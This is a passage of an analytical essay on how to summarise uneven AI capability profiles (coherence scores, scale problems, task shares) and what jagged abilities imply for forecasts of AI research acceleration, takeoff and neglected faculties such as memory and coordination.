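Fourati's coherence score is the average height of this curve between *p* = −1 and *p* = 1. For both GPT-4 and GPT-5, the coherence score calculated from Hendrycks and colleagues' domain scores, converted to percentages, is much lower than the average of those domain scores.

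| | *p* = 1 (average) | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 (geometric) | *p* = −1 (harmonic) | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

(The average of 58 is a point higher than the sum of the ten scores listed earlier.)

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because it scores zero on storing long-term memories. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a floor of one millionth of full marks, and the resulting score of 16 depends on that choice. The score would be 31 with a floor a thousand times higher and 8 with one a thousand times lower. The coherence score of 24 is less sensitive to the floor, because nearly all of it comes from positive values of *p*.

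Fourati also considers a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 for storing memories and is otherwise the same. The average would rise by only 3 points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55. A developer who wanted a higher coherence score would therefore work on memory first, which is what the measure is meant to encourage.

The main argument for penalizing unevenness is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, so a system with hardly any working memory can't be general, however well it does elsewhere. This argument has some force, but if poor memory makes a system reason badly, its reasoning score should already be low, and penalizing the low memory score too counts part of the same weakness twice.

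Fourati also offers evidence from other benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 10 to 18 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, depending on the version, which is closer to its coherence score of 24 than to its average of 58. GPT-4 scored 6 per cent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, which is close to its coherence score of 7. These two near matches are weak support, though, because a model's percentage on a benchmark depends on how hard the designers made the questions.

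Splitting a skill can also change which profile has the higher coherence score. The formula gives A about 2.8 and B 2, but after the split A drops to about 1.7, below B. Fourati's appendix shows the same problem with real scores. GPT-5 gets 70 for on-the-spot reasoning if the five skills within it are averaged using Hendrycks and colleagues' weights. The geometric mean is 19 with those weights and 5 with equal weights, because GPT-5 scored zero on one skill, adaptation. Fourati concludes that even 24 is too high. Another possible conclusion is that a fine enough list of skills will contain a zero for almost any mind, including ours, since people would do very badly on a test of echolocation.

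A second application in the same paper covers 17 benchmarks and four models from 2025. On the scores it lists, GPT-5.1 has a higher average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58.2 to 56.5, but Claude has the higher geometric mean, 42 to 40. The reversal is due to ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a computer screen, on which GPT-5.1 got 3.5 per cent and Claude got 36.2. Without that test, GPT-5.1 leads on both measures. Google's Gemini 3 Pro comes first by the average, the geometric mean and the coherence score, but its lead is already clear from the table of individual scores. It beat GPT-5.1 on 16 of the 17 benchmarks and trailed by a tenth of a percentage point on the other.

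### The missing y-axis

All these formulas assume that the levels on each axis are real quantities. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that they aren't. To say one improvement was bigger than another, we need a scale on which every step is the same size, as on a thermometer. To say "twice as capable", we also need a true zero. 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C, because 0°C is just the freezing point of water.

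Although test scores look like such a scale, a student who scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics isn't therefore 50 per cent better at it than one who scores 4. Lewis describes two gaps between a score and a conclusion, one between the score and the skill being tested, and another between that skill and what we care about. Both gaps usually preserve order, so the student with 6 is probably better, but they mostly don't preserve distances or ratios. Sprinting speed has a good scale, and faster footballers tend to be better, but a footballer who runs 10 per cent faster isn't 10 per cent better at football.

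The measures built for AI have the same problem. The distances between models on the Epoch Capabilities Index depend partly on the S-shaped curve used to build it, but Lewis points out that a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 per cent fits the data equally well. The index's zero is also arbitrary, so multiplying a model's index for mathematics by its index for programming would give a meaningless number.

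Time horizons at least have a zero. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The figure was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd and suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task, so the logarithm of the time horizon is closer to what we mean by capability.

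Taking logarithms, however, would make the product depend on the units. Opus 4.6's time horizon is about 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5, whether we count in minutes or hours. But the logarithm of its time horizon is 1.16 times as large as Opus 4.5's in minutes and 1.57 times as large in hours. A volume that includes this axis could therefore rank two systems differently depending on which unit the researchers used.

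Lewis doesn't claim that we know only the order. Most people would agree that the United States is further from North Korea in democracy than from Iceland, even though democracy has no unit. A commenter on the post adds that even temperature isn't simple, because thermometers that work on different physical principles disagree between the points where they are made to match, and that engineers settle for whatever scale predicts the outcome they need. The same standard seems right for a volume, which would be worth calculating if it predicted something that a plain average didn't.

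Some products pass that test because the quantities in them do multiply. A system that works ten times as fast as a person and runs in ten copies does a hundred times as much work, if the work divides neatly. If a job has three steps that succeed or fail independently, the chance of finishing it is the product of the chances at each step. A system with chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 finishes 8 per cent of the time. One with 0.5 at every step finishes 12.5 per cent of the time, although its average is lower. There is no similar reason to multiply memory, planning and social skill.

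### Counting tasks instead

The second reading of "volume", as the share of tasks a system can do, avoids the problem with scales. Suppose each task requires a certain level of each ability, and a system can do the task if it meets every requirement. Relabeling, squaring or splitting the axes doesn't change the tasks, so it doesn't change the share that the system can do.

The answer depends on which tasks we count and how much weight each one gets. If the requirements are spread evenly from 0 to 10 on all three axes, A can do 1 per cent of tasks, B 0.8 per cent and a typical person 0.1 per cent. These shares are proportional to the products, so multiplying the levels amounts to assuming that tasks are spread evenly. But most human work needs a bit of everything. Suppose that half the weight goes to jobs that need no more than the human level of any ability, but more than 0.1 of the third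 ability. B can do all of these jobs and A can't do any, so B's share rises to about 50 per cent and A's falls to 0.5 per cent.

There is no neutral way to weight tasks, since the number of possible tasks is infinite. Legg and Hutter's formula favours tasks with short descriptions, and Genewein and colleagues allow for favouring tasks of human interest. Lewis thinks that economic measures are perhaps the least bad summary of AI progress, because they measure things people care about. Weighting tasks by what employers pay for them would give economists a figure they could use. But the weights would shift as AI improved, because the price of a task tends to fall once a machine can do it cheaply, so a system's volume could shrink as it got better at a task.

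The geometry is still useful for thinking about combinations. Tao observes that in a space with many dimensions, the largest gains in volume often come from combining smaller, spikier sets. If A and B each do only the whole tasks they can manage alone, together they cover a volume of 17.6 (10 plus 8, minus an overlap of 0.4). If they can also cooperate within a task, with A supplying the first two abilities and B the third, their combined levels are 10, 10 and 2, and the volume is 200. Tao is thinking of teams of people, or people with AI tools, who have different strengths. He warns that the wrong combination may achieve the stated goal but have unwanted side effects.

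### Which rule to use

The average suits a broad comparison in which strengths can make up for weaknesses, such as choosing an assistant for an office where someone else can handle the occasional task it fails. The weakest ability is a better guide for a job that requires every ability and where nobody will step in. For example, System A would make a poor unsupervised manager if its third ability were remembering what it promised last week.

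For narrow dangers, a system's strongest ability matters most. A system that could design a new pathogen would be dangerous even if it were bad at geometry and humor, and an average over all its abilities would hide that. If an attack also takes planning and laboratory skill, we should look at the weakest of the abilities the attack needs and ignore the rest of the profile. Lewis's advice to "deflate to specifics" fits this case. To judge whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, he would look at incidents, insurance premiums and tests of hacking ability before any general index.

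*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that there is a true ranking between a mind with excellent logic and a bad memory and one with bad logic and an excellent memory. The same problem can arise even within mathematics. The post describes two Gemini 3 models. The first solved about 40 per cent of the ordinary FrontierMath problems and 20 per cent of the hardest ones, while the second solved about 60 per cent and 5 per cent. Averaging the two percentages puts the second model slightly ahead, but multiplying them puts the first far ahead. The post suggests tracking particular milestones and comparing sample outputs side by side instead.

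A volume therefore adds little to a plain table of abilities and loses much of the information in it. A system with levels of 2, 2 and 2 has a volume of 8, and so does one with levels of 80, 1 and 0.1, but no employer or safety official would treat the two alike. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and recommends publishing the average along with a measure of balance. The curve of *M*(*p*) is more informative than either, because it shows how heavily one must penalize weaknesses before the ranking of two systems changes.

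## What does a many-sided picture change in forecasts of takeoff?

Forecasts of takeoff usually treat AI capability as a single growing quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that nobody can plot such growth without putting all minds in a linear order, and Lewis objects that the existing indexes have neither equal steps nor a true zero. If they are right, saying that AI capability is growing exponentially means little. But Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was about designing better machines, so it depends only on the abilities used in that work.

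### Growth without a scale of intelligence

Researchers can measure progress at improving AI by the work it saves. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a "recursive gain" as a case where a system helps to build a successor that needs less effort for the next improvement of similar size, or that gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. Recursive self-improvement is a series of such gains in which each system helps to build the next. Hours of work and computing power are measured on scales with equal steps and a true zero, so researchers don't have to put planning, memory and social skill on a common scale.

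Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, track algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers can train an equally good model with less computing power. By their figures, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Better algorithms affect the pace of later research in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable AI systems, which help with the research. Cunningham and colleagues describe each effect by an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. With the number of researchers and chips held constant, progress in algorithms keeps accelerating by itself if

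*d* + *a* × *b* > 1

where *d* is the direct effect of better algorithms on the amount of improvement per year, *b* is their effect on AI capability, and *a* is the effect of AI capability on the amount of improvement per year. If the sum is exactly 1, a doubling of efficiency doubles the yearly improvement, and efficiency grows by the same percentage every year.

Small differences in the sum lead to very different forecasts. Suppose that algorithms are now becoming three times as efficient each year. After ten years, they will be 59,000 times as efficient if the sum stays at 1, but only about 1,700 times as efficient if it stays at 0.9. If it stays at 1.1, the mathematics gives infinite efficiency after just over nine years, so in practice the sum would have to fall at some point. Genewein and colleagues call this last kind of growth hyperbolic, and say that in finite systems friction typically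 bends the curve into an S shape long before it reaches infinity.

I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. On this model, there would be no explosion if each improvement made the next one hard enough to find.

Capability appears in the condition, but the scale used to measure it cancels out. If Epoch AI halved the size of the unit on its index, each unit would add half as much to research, but each improvement in algorithms would raise capability by twice as many units, so *a* × *b* would stay the same.

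The objection about scales does apply to the further claim that capability itself will accelerate. An index that rises from 100 to 110 to 120 in equal periods grows by 10 per cent and then by 9 per cent, but the exponential of that index grows by the same percentage in both periods. Capability could therefore be growing exponentially on one scale and more slowly on another. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 would be the same whichever scale was used.

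### The slowest step

AI research consists of many tasks, from choosing a question to fixing a crashed program, and a system with a jagged profile will speed up some of them more than others. Suppose that a project takes 100 days, of which 90 go on writing code and analysing results and 10 on deciding what to try. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, so it goes about 5.3 times as fast as before. In general, if a fraction *f* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest stays at its old speed, the whole speeds up by

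1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work sped up (*f*) | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 | *s* unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |

One missing ability can therefore hold research back for years, and research can then speed up suddenly when AI gains it. Suppose AI already does the coding and analysis, nine-tenths of the original work, 100 times as fast as people, so that research goes 9.2 times as fast as it used to. A later model learns to do the other tenth, deciding what to try, also 100 times as fast as people. Research now goes 100 times as fast as it originally did, and about eleven times as fast as it did just before. A forecaster who extrapolated the earlier pace would miss the jump,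 and so would one who took the plateau as a sign that AI had reached its limits.

Cheaper computing can't produce such a jump. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a thousand dollars in ten years. They expect any tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks. In the formula, cheaper AI raises *s*, but if *f* stays at 0.9, no value of *s* makes the whole more than ten times as fast. A larger speedup requires AI that can do more kinds of task.

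AI companies already report bottlenecks of this kind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic calls itself a textbook example of Amdahl's law, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so human attention now limits what the agents can contribute.

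OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the same shift. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Agents wrote code, gave technical help and monitored training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of their output. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

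### Substituting one task for another

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, but researchers can often do more of one task and less of another. A team that has poor judgement but can write code easily can try ten ideas where it would once have chosen one. If a team is short of chips, it can spend longer choosing which experiment to run.

The formula is a weighted harmonic mean of the two speeds, 1 and *s*. This is the *p* = −1 case of *M*(*p*), the family of averages that Fourati used to score uneven profiles. Economists use the same family to describe how easily one task can replace another, and a *p* closer to 0 means easier replacement. The next table shows the speed-up when AI accelerates 90 per cent of the work.

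| Replacement of one task by another | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 | *s* unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*p* = −1) | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| Some (*p* = −0.5) | 6.8 times | 28 times | 100 times |
| Easy (*p* = 0) | 7.9 times | 63 times | No limit |

With some replacement, the limit is a hundred times instead of ten, even though there is still a tenth of the work that AI can't do. The rows hardly differ when AI is ten times as fast as people, so it will be hard to tell from early automation data which row is right.

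Cunningham and colleagues report that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers' labour can replace computing power for experiments, but the result was inconclusive. As an easier alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice as much of both.

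### Acceleration in some abilities only

If capability has many dimensions, AI research could also accelerate without much change elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues divide capability into a narrow kind, which helps improve algorithms, and a broad kind, which produces economic value. Of the two, only the narrow kind appears in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and that it would be strongest where a computer can quickly check the answer, as in software, games and mathematics. Such a takeoff could solve famous mathematical problems while progress in messier fields stays slow.

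Whether the acceleration then spreads depends on how far improvement in one ability carries over to others. Burnham's "deep" and "contingent" worlds differ on this point. If training on mathematics and code improves everything, a narrow acceleration will soon become broad. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a less direct route, in which a system used only to raise benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning after release. Those algorithms could then pick up the abilities that the narrow system lacked.

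A narrow acceleration might also stop early. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI cuts what one of them needs to a thousandth. The total falls by almost half, and further work on that process barely reduces it until AI can improve the other one too. Some processes also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

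### Rival pictures of takeoff

The economist Tom Davidson built an early formal model of takeoff in 2023. He measured AI progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform, and takeoff by the time AI takes to go from performing 20 per cent of these tasks, weighted by economic value, to performing all of them. The model includes many tasks and allows for bottlenecks, but it ranks the tasks in a single order, by how much computing power AI needs for each. It therefore fixes in advance the order in which AI becomes able to perform them, and only how far AI has progressed through that order can vary.

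In 2026 Davidson and three co-authors extended this work to several technologies where advances in each speed up the others. Cunningham and colleagues explain that better AI also earns money, which pays for more chips and data to improve AI further. This economic loop depends on the broad abilities that customers pay for, so it would stay weak if AI progress sped up only in narrow areas.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper from the research organization Forethought, bases its forecast on the amount of research effort by AI systems and humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI systems of a given quality that each unit of computing power can run grows tenfold each year, and that the computing power available for running them grows 2.5 times a year. Together these would support 25 times as many AI researchers each year, while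 human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. If AI and human research effort each stood at 100 units, their total would rise from 200 to 2,604 in a year. They conclude that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who could make an equal contribution, which works only if AI systems can replace those researchers. A million copies of one system all lack the same abilities. A century of progress in ten years is a tenfold speed-up, so under the basic bottleneck formula AI would have to take over at least nine-tenths of all research work, including laboratory experiments. They accept that progress will be uneven, and expect it to be fastest in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and slower in particle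 physics and drug development, where experiments take time and money.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth would accelerate for long, partly because of bottlenecks and partly because good ideas become harder to find. Economists have evidence for the second reason. Work by Nicholas Bloom and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more researchers just to keep improving at a steady rate. In terms of the condition above, *d* is well below 1. But better seeds don't do agricultural research, so those industries had little or nothing corresponding to *a* × *b*. The evidence shows that AI's contribution to research has to be large, but not whether it will be. Even if Thorstad is right about the long run, a spurt could matter a great deal.

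Eric Drexler, an engineer, has long argued that advanced AI may consist of many specialized services that together do what a superintelligence would do. These would include research and development, so the technology could improve itself quickly without any single system improving itself. This fits a jagged profile well, because each service needs to be good at only one thing. Any step that nobody had yet built a service for would be the bottleneck.

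*Foom & Doom 1* argues nearly the opposite, that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists, that today's language models lack it, and that someone will eventually find it. The main evidence is the human brain. People invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design, which fits in a small genome and evolved from something like a chimpanzee's without much change. A person can learn to operate a new kind of robot without a special research project. An AI with the same core could likewise learn industrial design or robotics as it needed them.

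On this view, researchers could train a human-level system on something like one gaming graphics card. Getting to superintelligence from a system that seems irrelevant might take 0 to 30 person-years of work, compared with millions in the scenario *AI 2027*. Takeoff would be extremely fast even if AI did none of the research. One objection is that somebody would have found such a core already. The essay answers that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, may have a short proof even though nobody has found one.

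If such a core exists, most of the arithmetic about bottlenecks is irrelevant, because one discovery would supply all the missing abilities at once. The brain shows that one learning method can acquire very different skills. It is weaker evidence that the learning would be fast, since people take years to learn a profession and nobody masters them all. A machine could copy what it learned to other machines, but it would still have to learn it once, and some of that learning would require slow experiments. The figure of 0 to 30 person-years is also a guess about a method nobody has seen.

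Genewein and colleagues allow for most of these pictures. They describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up existing methods, a shift to a new paradigm, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement. Several could operate at once, and each would face frictions whose size nobody knows yet. The pathways also differ in how well they fill gaps in a profile. A collective can add a specialist, for example, whereas a larger model may have the same weaknesses as the smaller one.

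### Evidence from inside the laboratories

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of how strong the feedback is now. In recent years research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so efficiency has doubled about once for each doubling of effort. For the loop to sustain itself, each doubling of efficiency must bring at least one doubling of research effort. A doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points on Epoch's index, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

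They put the actual figure at about 9 per cent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, engineers reported being four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

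This estimate could be too high or too low. The engineers' answers were probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and research also needs computing power, which AI doesn't supply. In a July note, METR (2026) points out that Anthropic put its overall research speed-up at "well short of" twofold, and guesses that it would reach twofold when individual researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. A twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4 per cent per point. On the other hand, the 9 per cent is an average, and the effect seems to be growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the rate would be 19 per cent per point, well above the threshold. In their own note for METR (2026), two of the economists say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

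Anthropic began publishing an R&D Automation Index in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's six levels, from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI working entirely alone). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. In August Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

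To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 types in its most specific tier, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Having Claude grade Claude's work is a weakness. The 26 per cent is also the share of work that Claude leads, not a measure of how much faster research goes. If that work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of any larger gain would have to come from the work that people and Claude do together.

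The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic employees and saw unpublished data, including results for unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty, and found that growth in computing power didn't explain it. Researchers were using Claude mainly as an assistant.

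Some employees said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. This is compatible with METR's much lower figure. If half of the research went 12 times as fast and the rest went at its old speed, the research as a whole would go 1.8 times as fast.

METR's estimate has serious limits. It relies on an index of tasks that are easy to check, where a narrow acceleration would appear first, so it may exaggerate the improvement in AI generally. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning, because METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving others a roadmap for going faster.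 He agreed with many of the conclusions, and summarized METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times as fast. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and they made only small contributions, according to the news site The Decoder. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that picks the low apples on a tree. The robot saves a lot of work at first, but it can't reach the remaining apples, and adding more robots of the same height doesn't help.

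AI's judgement about research may be improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. But making a good choice at one point in a project is easier than directing the project for months. In the first half of 2026, people at OpenAI stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

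Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of the tasks that make up AI research, so that companies can report where AI does and doesn't help. OpenAI already uses a version with six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Figures for each phase would be more useful for forecasting than one overall percentage, because they would show which phase was slowing the others.

### Why forecast dates differ

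People who give different dates for "AGI" or "takeoff" are often forecasting different things. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a forecast in May 2026 for an AI that could build its own successor without help. In 2025 METR published forecasts of a threefold rise in the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency).

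| Milestone | What it requires | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern | Well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled person days | Already reached, according to OpenAI |
| Automated AI researcher | Advancing AI research under human supervision | March 2028 (target) |
| AI that could build its successor | Every step of AI development, without help | 60% chance by the end of 2028 (Clark) |
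| Effective compute growing three times as fast | Faster progress overall, whoever does the work | By 2029, 20% chance (median expert) or 8% (median superforecaster) |
| AGI as defined in *Foom & Doom 1* | Ambitious projects such as founding and running a large company | Probably 5 to 25 years |

Clark's 60 per cent and the 8 per cent from superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) could both be right, because an AI might be able to build its successor while a shortage of chips kept the overall pace from tripling. The pace could also triple before an AI was able to build its successor. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company for overlooking how much research could accelerate before AI had fully automated it. Some of the difference between the two forecasts probably reflects real disagreement, and they were also made nine months apart.

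Definitions that demand more abilities push the forecast date back, even if nobody changes their mind about any one ability, because the last ability to arrive sets the date. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, asks separately about a "weakly general" AI, which has to pass tests of language and mathematics and learn a video game, and a more demanding "general" one, which among other things has to assemble a model car. A breakthrough in mathematics could bring the first date much closer but barely move the second if robots still lacked the dexterity to build the car. In the four-axis model described earlier, the crossing dates also vary by ability and group of people, from already past to mid-2028.

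METR compared several kinds of task in 2025 and found that models' time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were dozens of times shorter than their horizons for software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at a similar rate. A horizon that is 64 times shorter is six doublings behind, so it reaches any given level two years later if both horizons double every four months, or three and a half years later if they double every seven. METR also found slower growth for self-driving cars, and an ability that grows more slowly falls further behind every year.

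### When one index is enough

Extrapolating a single index is still reasonable for some purposes. If abilities rise together and the gaps between them stay the same, a forecaster who knows those gaps can infer all the abilities from any one of them. The strong correlations among AI benchmarks make this a fair first assumption for a year or two ahead, for tasks similar to those in the index. For example, someone who wants to know whether next year's models will be better at programming can extrapolate the index.

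The method is much less reliable for predicting when an event will happen if that event depends on the weakest ability, as the full automation of AI research does. The index may rise at the same steady rate while a bottleneck holds the whole process back and after the bottleneck disappears. A forecaster would do better to identify the abilities that the event requires, extrapolate each one separately where data exist, and take the latest of the resulting dates. There are hardly any data on the ability to direct a long research project.

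## Which abilities receive the least work?

An ability is neglected only if it receives little work relative to its importance. AI systems' low scores on an ability don't show that, and neither does a shortage of tests for it.

### Low scores, few tests and little work

AI agents score low on coordination despite a lot of work on it. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites research in which teams of language models failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, partly because they lost information when passing work to one another. Developers now run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems, and OpenAI researchers say getting them to work together productively is still difficult.

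Long-term memory may be a similar case. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, from March 2026, still describes many systems as learning only during training or from the text they are given. Developers have an obvious reason to fix this, since an assistant that remembers last month's project is worth more to an employer. But AI companies don't publish budgets for each ability, so outsiders can't tell how much they spend on memory.

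Executive functions, such as planning and switching between tasks, have few good tests, but developers put plenty of work into them. An agent must plan to finish a long programming job, and developers spend heavily on training agents to do such jobs. Some abilities improve without direct work, as many language skills did in early models trained only to predict the next word.

Other abilities get little work because they matter little. Chatbots can't smell, for example, but few people would call that neglect unless they were building something like a robot cook.

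Measuring neglect requires judging importance as well as counting money or people. Suppose that planning matters five times as much as knowing one's own limits, and that 1,000 researchers work on planning and 20 on knowing one's limits. Planning then gets ten times as much work relative to its importance. That doesn't prove that researchers should switch, because extra people may achieve little on a problem that nobody knows how to approach. The count is also uncertain, because one large training run improves many abilities at once and there is no correct way to divide its cost among them.

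### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* divides human cognition into ten faculties. Two of them, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. Google's announcement of the framework lists the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing.

| Faculty | What it covers | Among the largest gaps in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | |
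| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring the rest | Yes |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Yes |
| Memory | Keeping and retrieving information | |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking | Yes |
| Executive functions | Setting goals, planning, restraint, flexibility | Yes |
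| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular fields | |
| Social cognition | Understanding other people and responding well | Yes |

To build a profile, testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. These percentages give all ten faculties a common unit, which is missing from the ability levels in Prunty and colleagues' study of workplace tasks. They can't show how far a system exceeds the best person in the sample.

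Each test should isolate one faculty, and developers shouldn't have access to the questions. Isolating a faculty is hard when the system has tools. For example, if it can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures searching instead of memory.

Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of the winners, describes entries on metacognition and executive functions. The executive functions entry won its category. So people are working on the shortage of tests, though $200,000 is a small sum for a company like Google.

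### Competence and coordination

The framework lists cooperation as a social skill, along with negotiation, persuasion and deception. Imas and colleagues give it a more important role. In their economic model, people and AI systems form firms, and each worker has two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding and writing. Coordination is whatever helps workers work together, such as understanding shared norms or communicating efficiently.

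In their example, a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence *L* is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores on the two tasks. It is 1.8 for a firm of coders but 5 for an equal mix of coders and writers. An AI that scored 3 at both tasks would be more competent than either specialist alone, but less competent than the mixed team. If a firm has *m* workers with an average coordination of *c*, its output per worker is

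*L* × *e*^(1.75 × *m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last factor lowers output to account for the difficulty of coordinating workers, and it keeps shrinking as the firm grows if *c* is below 1. Output per worker therefore peaks when the firm has 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1 workers.

| Coordination (*c*) | Best number of workers | Output per worker at that size, if *L* = 5 |
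|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 13.8 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 22.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 27.1 |
| Above 1 | No limit | No limit |

Doubling a firm's competence would double its output but leave its best size unchanged. Better coordination makes larger firms worthwhile. If coordination is above 1, each additional worker raises the output of the others, so an AI firm could keep growing until it ran out of customers.

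Imas and colleagues call an AI supercompetent if it is better than every human at both tasks but has a coordination of at most 1. A supercooperative AI has a coordination above 1 but doesn't beat the best human at every task. In their model, an artificial superintelligence is better than every human at both tasks and has a coordination above 1. A supercompetent AI with only average human coordination still works best in groups of about seven copies. They think poor coordination helps explain why AI has changed the economy so little, even though it matches or beats people at many tasks.

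They call their formula a little "ad hoc" and say their scenarios aren't forecasts. Still, the distinction is useful because most benchmarks test one system working alone and so measure only competence.

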